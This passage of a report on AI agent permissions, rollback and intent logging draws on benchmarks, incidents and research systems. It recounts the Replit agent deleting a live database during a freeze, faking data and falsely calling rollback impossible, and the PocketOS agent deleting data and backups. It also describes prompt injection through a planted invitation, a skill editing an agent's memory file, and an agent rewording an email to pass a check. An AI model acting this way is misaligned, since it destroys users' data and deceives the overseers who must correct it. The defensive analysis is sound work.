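Choi and colleagues built a benchmark from pairs of cases like the two versions above. The cases in each pair have the same current permissions and the same revocation but opposite correct answers. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so one that always replies "allow" scores zero. Given a short automatic extract of the events, four open models solved 0, 0, 0 and 2 of 16 pairs. When a trusted system also supplied the correct decision, they solved 16, 16, 16 and 15.

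GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs with the full history and none with the extract. Both halves of each pair had produced identical extracts, so no system could have told them apart using the extract. The low scores therefore don't show that the models reason badly.

A second experiment is closer to how an assistant with a memory works. Two models, Qwen and Gemma, read events in batches and kept their own notes, then were shown a revocation and asked who was still authorised.

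| Information given to the model | Qwen, pairs solved of 96 | Gemma, pairs solved of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | 57 | 61 |
| The full history | 90 | 86 |
| An exact list of grants | 94 | 88 |

The exact list always fitted within the space allowed for notes, so lack of room doesn't explain the lower scores. Some of Gemma's notes recorded a permission but omitted the earlier one on which it depended. In other cases the notes were sufficient, but Gemma still gave the wrong answer. When Choi and colleagues computed the answers mechanically from Gemma's notes on expiring permissions, the results were correct for 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma itself solved only 15 of those 30.

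In a separate test, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in each of two sets of 128 cases. All eight went ahead when its decisions took effect directly, but none did when a program first checked them against a trusted record. The cases were artificial and few models were tested, but the result supports recording and enforcing permissions outside the language model.

### Remedies and their costs

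Short-lived tokens are the simplest remedy. If revocation only prevents renewal, a token with lifetime *L* keeps working for at most *L* after the user withdraws permission, and for *L*/2 on average if the moment of withdrawal is random. For a one-hour token, the average is 30 minutes. A five-minute token reduces it to two and a half minutes but requires 288 renewals a day instead of 24. An authorisation server outage longer than five minutes will also interrupt every task.

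Delegation can undo this benefit. If each of *d* agents in a chain exchanges its token just before it expires for a new one with the full lifetime *L*, and no server checks for revocation, access can last up to *d* × *L*. Three one-hour tokens would give three hours of access. A server can prevent this by never issuing a token that outlasts the one exchanged for it. Expiry also won't stop Friday's queued message if the queue doesn't check the token again.

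A limit on the number of uses restricts how much an assistant can do rather than how long it can act. If Ruth authorises one message, a copy of the credential is useless once the assistant has sent that message. Such a limit suits a payment or an email better than watching an inbox, where nobody knows in advance how many reads the task needs. The service must keep a count that all its machines share and handle lost confirmations. If the assistant receives no confirmation that its message went out, it may try again and either send a duplicate or use up its allowance without success. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a specification for giving agents access to applications, requires a unique label for each intended action so that a repeated request doesn't carry it out twice.

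Shared revocation signals are messages that tell other services when a user has withdrawn permission. They could reach the scheduling agent's company within seconds, without the constant renewals that short-lived tokens require. But every company in the chain must agree to receive the signals, verify who sent them and act on them. A recipient can't distinguish a lost signal from no revocation, so the sender needs confirmation from each one. Each recipient also learns something about the user's connections, which Ruth might not want if one of them is to a hospital.

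A check just before an action takes effect is the only one of the four that directly stops a job already waiting in a queue. Khan built such a check, SoundGate, as a separate program that receives every proposed action. In his 1,200 runs, it blocked all the actions that had previously taken effect during a pause. It added about a millisecond to each change and could handle around 12,000 requests a second, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

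Making sure that nothing bypasses the gate takes more work. Developers must route every tool through it and decide what happens when it is unavailable. Blocking everything is safe but can halt legitimate work. The gate's operator also can't control a queue inside another company's service. For Ruth's Friday message, the check would have to happen before the assistant handed the job to the mail provider, or the provider would have to run its own check.

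Permission may also still be valid after circumstances have changed. Zhu and colleagues include an optional check for this in OpenPort. The server takes a fingerprint of the relevant data when it prepares an action for approval and again just before carrying it out. If Ruth approved moving a meeting and someone has since changed the meeting, the fingerprints won't match and the server must refuse. She then has to approve the move again. South warns that people who face too many such requests will start approving them by reflex, so a service that applied the check to every small change could make it less effective for important ones.

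A check of this kind can stop a late message, but it protects less against unwanted reading. The assistant gets the data as soon as it reads a message, and a later revocation can't take that data back. For Ruth's mailbox, short-lived tokens and fast signals matter more, because they limit how much the assistant can copy after she withdraws permission.

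## Reversing an agent's actions: incident reports and rollback systems

Checks and short-lived tokens limit what an assistant can do next, but if it has already deleted a file or paid a bill, someone has to repair the result. In the two best-known accidents with coding agents, the owners got their data back, but not because of anything the agents did.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted his live database. According to SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, Lemkin said the agent then fabricated reports and user data to cover up the deletion.

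In a 19 July post quoted in a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, he wrote that the agent had also called a database rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have abandoned data he could still recover. The agent's statement, like Copilot's assurance that it would not retain a fact, was not evidence of what was stored, so a user should check the platform's own controls for a restore option. Only Lemkin's account supports the claim that the data was recovered, and it is unclear whether any was permanently lost.

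Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. Separation addresses the cause most directly, because an agent that can access only the development database cannot delete the production one.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jeremy Crane, reported that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to Railway, its hosting provider. According to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its credentials didn't match, and it tried to fix the problem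 by deleting a storage volume.

That volume held the live data, and deleting it took nine seconds. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* relays Crane's explanation that the damage spread so far because the backups were on the same volume, Railway's API required no confirmation, and the agent's credentials worked across environments.

The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS meanwhile worked from an old backup with large gaps and rebuilt what it could by hand. Railway at first could not say whether it could recover the data, but later restored it "apparently in full", Tom's Hardware reported. Railway already delayed some deletions by 48 hours, and after the accident it extended the delay to deletions that programs request.

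### What decided recovery

Lemkin recovered his database because Replit had kept a record of its earlier state and gave him a way to restore it. PocketOS also had backups, but the agent's credentials allowed it to delete them. Railway must have had another copy, or a way to retrieve deleted data, that PocketOS could not use itself. Crane was lucky. He had no reason to expect another copy, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups, according to the technology site Botcrawl.

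A backup therefore protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. A company can check this in advance by listing everything those credentials can delete and asking whether a complete copy would remain.

A delay before deletion works even when the credentials are too broad, provided someone notices the mistake in time, as Crane did well within 48 hours. But the same policy that would have prevented PocketOS's outage would leave Ruth's deleted chat readable for two more days, so a provider may need different delays for a company's database and a user's private messages.

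### How far to trust the incident reports

The published accounts disagree on basic facts. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that Lemkin had no way to roll back the changes, while Fortune wrote that he recovered the data manually. Crane's post of 25 April dates the PocketOS deletion to the previous afternoon, but the AI Incident Database report dates it to the 25th. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is an entry in the organisation's incident monitor with an AI-generated summary. It lists "significant data loss" although Railway restored the data, so a count of losses based on such entries would be wrong.

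The people and companies describing these incidents also have a stake in how they are understood. Crane had to answer to his own customers, and he blamed Railway's systems more than the model. Replit and Railway sell services to developers and had reason to emphasize their repairs. The Replit agent's statement that it "panicked" is generated text, which is much weaker evidence of the cause than a log of its commands would be.

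Both cases became news because a founder wrote about them publicly. The software engineer Vanlightly found a similar case by chance, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out. A mistake that someone reverses in a minute is unlikely to attract attention, and a company may prefer to hide a serious loss. The reports therefore show how recovery can succeed or fail, but not how often each happens.

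### Snapshots and version history

A snapshot is a copy of a file, database or whole machine that software saves before the agent acts. The software confirms that the copy is complete, lets the action proceed and restores the copy if something goes wrong. A version history keeps a series of earlier states, so the user can choose how far back to go.

Restoring a snapshot can erase other people's later work in a database, as it did in Waghmare and Sufi's text files. In one of their tests, an agent created a table and another writer added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database exactly to its starting state but also destroyed that row.

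A conditional reversal is safer. The software records the old value and the value the agent wrote, and restores the old one only if the agent's value is still there. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this method undid the agent's change when nobody else had edited the row, and did not change the row when someone had.

Undoing the latest change in a version history can also remove the wrong work. Git, the system most programmers use to track changes, has a command that undoes the latest set of changes, known as a commit. When a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, this command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's. The software must identify which commit to undo instead of always undoing the latest one.

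Rolling back an agent's actions also involves restoring the agent's own state. *Revisable by Design* points out that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point but can reverse changes to the outside world only in part. If the software restores only the context, an agent that has paid a bill loses its record of the payment and may pay it again. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns the context and the agent's working environment to the same moment, and gives the agent a short note about what it tried so that it doesn't repeat the failed approach. This works only for environments that the software controls, which do not include a colleague's inbox.

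### Staged commitment

With staged commitment, the software holds an action back until the rest of the task passes its checks. *Cordon* (2026) applies this to a whole task. The software records reversible changes as the agent works, but puts messages and other external effects in a holding area. When the agent finishes, the software checks the task as one unit, including whether the agent was authorized to take each step. If everything passes, it releases the effects. Otherwise it discards them and reverses the recorded changes.

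Holding every action until the end of a task can make an agent useless, since it may need a real confirmation number to continue. The Atomix system (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats reversible and irreversible actions differently. It makes refundable reservations immediately and cancels them if the task fails. It holds emails and transfers until the end, and gives the agent a receipt confirming only that the message is queued.

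Ruth's assistant could have used this method when it moved her meeting and wrote to her colleague. It would have kept the message in the queue while it moved the meeting. If the calendar change had failed, the assistant would have deleted the message without sending it.

An item may sell out or rise in price while the software holds the purchase. Staging also can't make two irreversible actions succeed or fail together, because the software has to release one first, and that action will already have taken effect if the second fails. Only the companies that receive the requests could prevent this, by agreeing on a way to confirm both at once.

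### Sagas and a travel booking

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed another method, the saga, in 1987, for database jobs that ran too long to lock everything they touched. A saga splits a job into steps *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, and gives each step a compensating action, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. If the step after *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

so that it compensates for the most recent step first. The order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. An airport transfer, for instance, may use the flight's booking number, so the system should cancel the transfer while the flight still exists. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) keeps the order unambiguous by having an agent finish each external call before it starts the next.

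Suppose an assistant books a trip with a refundable hotel room for $300, a non-refundable flight for $200 and a refundable rental car for $100, and one of the bookings fails.

| Order of booking | What fails | What the saga does | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, flight, car | Car | Finds no refund for the flight, then cancels the hotel and recovers $300 | $200 |
| Hotel, car, flight | Car | Cancels the hotel and recovers $300 | $0 |
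| Hotel, car, flight | Flight | Cancels the car and then the hotel, and recovers $400 | $0 |

The assistant loses nothing if it buys the non-refundable $200 flight last. If the trip also needs a non-refundable $80 concert ticket, no order is completely safe. If each purchase has a 10% chance of failing, buying the flight first risks an average loss of 0.1 × $200 = $20, compared with 0.1 × $80 = $8 for buying the ticket first.

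How well a saga can undo an agent's actions depends on its list of compensating actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that logs each tool an agent uses and works out the rollback order from the log. To find the matching cancellation, the system checks the tool's description, then the developer's instructions, and finally queries a language model. If it finds none, it assumes that the tool changed nothing. It would therefore skip the non-refundable flight, and its rollback report could omit the lost $200. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is a simplification. Waghmare and Sufi make the safer choice of treating any unrecognised action as irreversible.

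### Tests of rollback systems

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for undo in language-model agents in *GoEX*. They argued that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the code that would produce it, so an agent could often act first and let the user reverse the result. GoEX offers two methods for databases. In the first, a language model writes a reversing command, and the software tests it on a small imitation of the database. In the second, the database holds the change open until the user accepts or rejects it. The second method guarantees that the change can be reversed, but it slows the system down, and other users may have to wait.

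When an action can't be undone, GoEX limits the possible damage by giving the agent fewer permissions, for example by letting it read mail but not send it. The paper describes a design and reports no recovery rates. Later researchers have measured them, though under artificial conditions.

Mohammadi and colleagues gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing while GPT-4.1 handled 30 customer-service tasks. Atomix completed 17 of the tasks (57%) without leaving duplicates or stray changes. Most of the alternatives, including a saga, did so in 0% to 7% of tasks. But restoring a checkpoint and trying again succeeded in 16 tasks, so on this test Atomix had no clear advantage over a much simpler method.

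The difference appeared with emails. Each method went through 500 trials in which the task failed or the software abandoned it, so the email should not have gone out.

| Method | Emails that went out wrongly, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email action wrongly classified | 300 |

The saga failed because it acts only after the email has been sent. Two other methods that hold messages back also let none through. Atomix sent all 500 emails in matching trials where it should have, so it did not succeed simply by blocking everything. The last row is the most relevant to practice, since staging protects only actions that someone has labelled correctly. Mohammadi and colleagues built their own simplified versions of the competing methods, so commercial systems might do better.

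An agent may also repeat an action because the confirmation was lost, as when a payment service charges a card but its reply never arrives. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this in 12 business tasks, running each trial once normally and once with the confirmation lost. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the confirmation was lost, they completed only 46.7% of the trials they could complete normally. Agents that simply tried again repeated the action in 53.3% of trials.

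The usual way to prevent duplicate actions is to give each intended action a unique label, as OpenPort does. In three of the 12 tasks, the services checked these labels, and the agents recovered every time without a duplicate. In five tasks whose services had no protection against repeats, every retry produced a duplicate. A log kept on the agent's side barely helped, because it recorded the request but not whether the service had carried it out. The main experiment used two small models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the result for unprotected services should also apply to larger models that retry without checking.

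### Agents repairing their own mistakes

In these tests the researchers caused the failures. An agent's own mistakes are harder to spot because the tool usually reports success. For *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 such mistakes from agents' attempts at simulated tasks, restored the situation just after each one and had 12 models continue from there. The models got either no help, a notice that something was wrong, the location of the error, or a repair plan.

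A "complete recovery" required the model to correct the error, finish the task and, if there was a simulated user, tell that user about the mistake.

| Help given | Best model: corrected | Best model: complete recovery | All models: corrected | All models: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice of an error | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Location of the error | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
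| Repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol was the best model. Some of the mistakes could not be repaired, which lowers all the scores. Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 had no fix, demonstrated a working fix for 57 and could not determine whether the other 57 had one. For mistakes with a demonstrated fix, GPT-6.1-sol with a plan completed 54% of recoveries in the two environments where it ran. Deleted records were especially hard to restore. Even with a plan, the open models restored them in 2 of 60 runs for which a fix existed.

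An agent can complete a task without repairing an earlier mistake. In AppWorld, an environment of simulated personal apps, 40 of the 84 continuations that completed the task left the original error in place, sometimes including a duplicate payment. Users can't start a rollback if they don't know that anything went wrong. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the mistake in 74% of its customer-service runs, but no other model did so in more than 6%.

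Mistakes also differed in how long they stayed repairable. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 mistakes step by step in one environment. Nine were impossible to repair as soon as they happened, while 14 were still repairable at the end of the task. Faster detection would not have helped with those nine, which the agent could only have prevented. The tasks and users were simulated, so the proportions may differ in real accounts.

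### Effects that no rollback reaches

None of these methods can make Ruth's colleague forget a message he has read, and staging would have helped only while it was waiting.

Money is easier to return than information. A refund leaves the user roughly where she started because one dollar is as good as another, but no substitute can undo the disclosure of information. The recipient may also have acted on the information, perhaps by telling a manager, and the user would then have to reach everyone who had heard it. Patil and colleagues give deleting a sent Slack message as an example of undo, but deletion works only if nobody has seen the message.

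Even a refundable action can disclose information. Atomix makes reservations immediately, so a hotel next to the hospital would learn that Ruth planned to stay there even if the software cancelled an hour later. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this so that Atomix can work with companies that have not changed their own systems. Lost time is also hard to make up. Railway restored PocketOS's data, but PocketOS's customers had already spent hours without normal service.

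Ding and colleagues found that reversing external effects was the rarest kind of rollback in the systems they surveyed. They point out that an agent must record its changes as it makes them, or later software will have nothing to reverse.

### Approval only before irreversible actions

An assistant could ask for approval only before actions whose effects can't be reversed, and carry out the rest freely. This would take less of users' attention and reduce the reflexive approvals that South warns about. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a graded version, in which an agent may make restorable changes and report them afterwards, and may spend from an agreed budget on actions it can compensate for. It must ask each time before doing anything that is hard to recover from, and must never take an irreversible action on its own.

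The objection is that agents misjudge which actions are irreversible. The Replit agent said a recoverable deletion was permanent, and the PocketOS agent deleted a volume as a routine fix. These are two anecdotes, and the experiments described here do not measure how well models judge reversibility. But the experiments show that even people who label tools in advance find it difficult to judge. Waghmare and Sufi compared developers' hints for 481 tools with their own draft labels, and the two differed for 118. The hints would have let 20 tools run without approval where the draft labels required it, and would have required approval for 41 where the labels did not.

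One reason is that whether an action can be reversed depends on circumstances that a tool's name doesn't reveal. Closing a browser tab with an unsaved draft in a plain text box was reversible in the versions of Chromium and Firefox that Waghmare and Sufi tested, but not in Safari. With a more elaborate text editor, the draft was lost in all three. A deleted storage volume can be recovered if its backups are elsewhere, but may not be if they are on the volume itself.

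Fixed rules outside the model can reduce the risk by treating every unfamiliar action as irreversible, but they may not reduce the number of requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied several policies to recorded runs of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some runs contained hidden instructions designed to misdirect the agent, and the researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of these.

| Policy | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Harmful actions stopped for approval, of 29 |
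|---|---|---|
| Ask before severe actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before every change | 1,895 | 18 |
| Ask according to reversibility, and before possible disclosures | 1,904 | 29 |

The reversibility policy caught more harmful actions than a policy that covered every change, but it required asking the user slightly more often. It caught the 11 additional actions only because it treated visiting a web page as a possible disclosure of private data, which a web address can carry. At least for tasks like these, the reason to use the policy is therefore more that it catches the right actions than that it saves the user's attention.

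Staging could save some of that attention by collecting a task's irreversible actions and presenting them together at the end. Ruth would see the message to her colleague beside the calendar change it explains, and could remove the reason for her absence before anyone read it. The software would still have to check her approval again before carrying out the actions because, as Zhou and Zhang note, the approval for a delayed action may no longer be valid when the action runs.

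## Recording inferred intent before an action: design and evidence

To approve a queued message sensibly, or to repair the damage from one that has gone out, Ruth needs to know what the assistant thought she wanted. The usual action log, the stored record of what an assistant did, leaves this out. Its line for the message about her treatment might read:

`14:02:10 | send_mail | to: team list | delivered`

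Suppose Ruth wanted to tell only her colleague Daniel about her treatment, but her assistant sent the message to the whole team. The log shows when the message was sent and to whom, but not why the assistant chose the team list, and the right repair depends on that reason.

### Four causes of one wrong message

Ruth's request was "Move the team meeting to Thursday and let Daniel know I'm away for treatment." The table lists four ways this request could have led to the same mistake and what the assistant would have written down before acting in each case.

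| Cause | Entry written before the action | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Misread request | Goal: explain the change to everyone invited to the meeting | Make the assistant ask when it is unsure who should receive private information |
| Wrong assumption | Goal: tell Daniel. Assumption: the team list is Daniel's address, according to a saved memory | Correct the saved memory and anything derived from it |
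| Planted instruction | Goal: tell Daniel. Source for the recipient: a meeting invitation that asks for all notices to go to the team list | Remove the invitation, stop documents from choosing recipients, and check what else the invitation affected |
| Faulty execution | Goal: tell Daniel. Expected effect: one message to Daniel's own address | Fix the mail tool |

The third cause is possible because a language model receives the user's request and any retrieved documents as one text. It can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction from the user, and attackers exploit this by planting such sentences.

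Choosing the wrong repair leaves the cause in place. If the saved memory was at fault but Ruth's provider retrained the assistant to read requests more carefully, her next private message to Daniel would also reach the team. If the invitation was at fault but Ruth corrected Daniel's address, the invitation could misdirect another of her messages the next day, as well as messages from anyone else who received it.

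An attack on an assistant's memory can look like an ordinary wrong assumption weeks later. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scan of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that users can extend with add-ons called skills. One skill instructed the assistant to edit MEMORY.md, a file that influences its behaviour in later sessions. An attacker could use the same route to plant a false address. To trace the resulting error, an investigator would need to know which memory the assistant relied on and where that memory came from.

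A more detailed ordinary log would help with some of this. If it kept the exact address the model passed to the mail tool, an engineer could recognise faulty execution. If it also kept everything the model read, the engineer would find the request, the saved memory and the invitation. But the model had read all three before it chose the address, so the engineer would still have to guess which one it had followed.

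### A sample entry

An entry for the message, this time with the correct recipient, might look like this.

| Field | Content | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| User's words | "Move the team meeting to Thursday and let Daniel know I'm away for treatment." | Software, by copying |
| Inferred goal | Tell Daniel, and nobody else, why Ruth will be absent on Tuesday afternoons | Model |
| Assumptions and confidence | "Daniel" is the Daniel on Ruth's team (95%). Ruth wants him to know the reason as well as the dates (80%) | Model |
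| Sources relied on | Ruth's request; Daniel's entry in her contacts | Model |
| Other sources in the context | The meeting invitation; two saved memories | Software |
| Permission used | Ruth's Gmail connection, with the scope "gmail.modify" | Software |
| Expected effects | One message to one address; no change to the calendar | Model |
| Can be undone | No, once the message has gone out | A fixed list of tools |
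| Time of writing | 14:02:07 | Software |

The last column matters because some fields are more reliable than others. Software can copy Ruth's words exactly and list everything that entered the context, as it does for a lineage graph. Only the model can supply the goal and the assumptions, which may be wrong or incomplete.

The entry therefore has two fields for sources, one for the model's own list of what it relied on and one for the software's list of every possible source. Ameur and colleagues found that a rule that kept only the inputs most similar to a memory missed some that had contributed to it. The model's list could also leave out sources, and an investigator can use the software's list to look for them.

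The second assumption shows why the entry is useful before anything goes wrong. Ruth's sentence could mean "tell Daniel that I'm having treatment" or "I'm having treatment, so tell Daniel I'll be away". The assistant is 80% confident and nobody can unsend the message, so it should probably ask her first.

A provider can test such percentages against users' later corrections, and without that test it has no evidence that they are accurate. If the assistant gives 100 of its inferences an 80% chance of being right and only 60 are, the figure is too high, and the provider should make the assistant ask users what they mean more often.

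An assistant would not need to record inferred intent for most of its actions. Most tools in Waghmare and Sufi's catalogue change nothing outside the agent, and an ordinary log of what the assistant read is enough for those.

### Why the entry must come first

After the message had reached the team, the assistant could read about the mistake and produce an explanation to fit it. The Replit agent's statement that it "panicked" was such an explanation. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for power grids, vehicles and other critical systems, distinguishes narratives that merely rationalise an outcome from explanations that provide testable evidence about it. A statement written beforehand is easier to test because the model could not adapt it to the result.

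Recording the intent before acting also helps if the program crashes. If the assistant logs only completed actions, a crash just after it sends a message leaves no record of that message in the log. With an earlier entry, the log would contain an intent without an outcome, and the assistant could check the sent folder before trying again.

The third reason is that nobody can reliably add the information later. Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can recover a field that the log omitted and nothing else preserved.

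A developer can enforce this order by placing a gate, like Khan's SoundGate, between the assistant and the services it uses. The assistant stores its entry and receives an identifier, which it attaches to the proposed action. The gate looks up the entry and blocks the action if the entry is missing or its expected effects don't match the action. Otherwise, the gate passes the action on and adds the outcome to the log. In the example, if the entry listed one message to Daniel's address, the gate would block a message to the team list.

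### How a hash chain exposes changes

An entry written in advance is little use as evidence if someone can edit it afterwards. A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, and changing a single letter gives a completely different number. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins the two texts. Suppose the team did receive Ruth's message, and an engineer later changes the recorded goal so that the mistake looks like what Ruth asked for. The short hashes in the table are invented, since real ones have 64 characters.

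| Entry | Contents | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal: tell Daniel (changed to "tell the team") | 3f9a | c07d |
| 2 | Action: message to the team list | 81be | 5e12 |
| 3 | Outcome: delivered | d640 | 09af |

The engineer changed only the first entry, but none of the three hashes now matches, so anyone who recomputes the chain will notice the change at once.

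However, the engineer could also replace the stored hashes with the recomputed ones, because anyone can run a hash function. The new chain would be consistent. To detect this, someone outside the provider's control must hold a copy of the latest hash. If Ruth's phone received "d640" when the message went out, a chain that now ends in "09af" cannot be the original. The copy would also expose an engineer who deleted the last two entries, which would leave a shorter but valid chain.

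The chain also shows only the order of the entries in the log. A provider could write all three after the event and date the first one 14:02:07. Proving that the statement came before the action requires an outside party to receive the statement's hash before the action. The mail service could be that party if it stored the hash with the request to send the message.

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of logs on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can alter an entry unnoticed. Level 1 prevents people from deleting or reordering entries, level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures, which let outsiders check the record without relying on the system that produced it. Nian and colleagues warn that signing an old log does not show that it was unaltered before it was signed. If an engineer changed the recorded goal on Monday and the provider signed the log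 on Tuesday, the signature would protect the false version.

Some of these properties can be proved mathematically. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a programming framework in which a checker approves, rejects or escalates each proposed action. The paper proves that every decision adds exactly one entry to the log and that no step of the program changes an existing entry. The proof covers only steps taken inside the framework. An administrator could still edit the log file with another program, so a hash chain would still be useful.

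Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls. For 99% of calls, the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Language models typically take between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay is less than 1% of even the fastest of these response times.

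That measurement does not include the time a model needs to write down its intent. If an entry had 100 tokens and the model produced 50 tokens a second, writing it would take two seconds, about 240 times as long as Aegis's check. That delay would be negligible before a private email but annoying before each of 200 small changes to a spreadsheet. The assistant could instead write one entry for all 200 changes, as long as they had the same goal and the entry set limits on them.

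### Measuring how much a log records

*Auditable Agents* also proposes measures of how complete a log is. The two most relevant here are the action coverage rate and record fidelity. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all:

ACR = relevant actions in the log ÷ all relevant actions

Record fidelity is the share of necessary fields that the log contains for each action, averaged over only the actions that appear in the log.

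Suppose Ruth's assistant takes four relevant actions and the log includes three of them, which gives an action coverage rate of 3/4, or 75%. If each action needs four fields and the log has four, two and one of them for the three actions it includes, record fidelity is

(4/4 + 2/4 + 1/4) ÷ 3 ≈ 58%

Record fidelity and the action coverage rate must appear together. If the developer removed the worst-recorded action from the log, record fidelity would rise to 75%, although the log would contain less information. The action coverage rate would fall to 50%, so readers could see the omission.

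Record fidelity has a more serious limitation for this purpose, because Nian and colleagues define the necessary fields as those needed to reconstruct an action's effect on the outside world. The recipient, text and time of Ruth's message would satisfy this definition, so a log could score 100% on both measures without recording anything about what the assistant thought she wanted.

Their framework still supplies a good argument for recording intent. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that the log never contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the system followed the rule, however many events it records. For example, a provider might require its assistants to ask before acting on an assumption with less than 90% confidence. Detailed records of messages would not show whether the assistants obeyed this rule if they left out the assumptions.

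The framework also includes the stages of a task, which may not be clear from isolated actions. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent changes the text and tries again. A person then approves the second version. If the log has only the email that went out, an investigator can't tell whether the agent corrected an honest mistake or looked for wording that would get past the check. With the two entries of intent, the investigator could see whether the goal had changed along with the text.

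### What *Auditable Agents* found in existing systems

Nian and colleagues looked for security weaknesses in six open-source agent projects, arguing that an insecure system is unlikely to produce a trustworthy log. Their scanning program reported 617 weaknesses and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. The researchers did not calculate action coverage or record fidelity for any real system.

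This evidence is indirect, because a tool's security doesn't determine whether it keeps an accurate log. The count may also be too high. When the researchers later ran a newer version of the program on OpenClaw, it produced 680 warnings and classified 615 of them as likely false alarms, mostly because they concerned privileges that OpenClaw deliberately grants its extensions. For the six projects, the program placed 134 of the 617 findings in its highest confidence category, which is a safer figure to rely on.

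Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless tool calls (1.2%). For each call, it recorded the tool, its full arguments and output, the time, and the decision to allow the call, block it or hold it for a person to review. The record identified the agent that made the call better than the chain of agents and people behind it, and it had no field for inferred intent.

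Nian and colleagues also proposed a method for investigators to use when the logs are missing. It hides a statistical signal in the words that each agent generates, and an investigator with the right key can use it to estimate which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifying labels, a separate measure of attribution fell to 21% to 25%, though other methods reached at most about 4%. Even perfect attribution would identify only the author of Ruth's message and not its purpose.

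The researchers built the tools that produced all three sets of results, and they did not fully audit any system. They examined only open-source software, so commercial assistants may keep better records than outsiders can see. The work is good evidence that signed logging before an action is practical, but weaker evidence about how badly current systems perform.

### Which record formats include intent

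Several other researchers have designed records for AI systems, and most of them aim at something other than inferred intent.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends a general standard for recording where data came from. Its software records each tool an agent runs, with the tool's inputs and outputs, and links it to the model calls that led to it. The software also links each model call to its prompt, its reply and details such as the model's name and settings. These links form a graph that an investigator can follow backwards from a result to everything that contributed to it.

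One demonstration used a system under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent helps to control a metal 3D printer. The agent compares predictions for the next layer of metal and chooses the settings. Each choice affects later ones, so one mistake can spoil many layers. A graph of the recorded steps lets engineers trace a problem to the layer, prompt and sensor data where it began. The demonstration showed which questions an investigator could ask, but it did not measure how often the answers were right.

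In Ruth's case, such a graph would show that the model had read the invitation before it sent the message. If the model's reply had included an explanation, the graph would contain that too. But PROV-AGENT has no separate field for explanations, so an engineer could not search for every action in which the assistant had assumed something about a recipient.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a log that covers a model's life from the choice of training data to deployment and monitoring. The log records who approved each step and that person's reasons. In one example, an imaginary bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The log would show which version of the model was running, which instructions it had and who had authorised its release, but not how the chatbot had understood the customer's question.

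The proposal does record intent at a higher level. When an organisation selects a model, it notes the intended uses and those it wants to exclude. That record could show that nobody had approved Ruth's assistant to handle medical information, which is a different failure from misreading her request.

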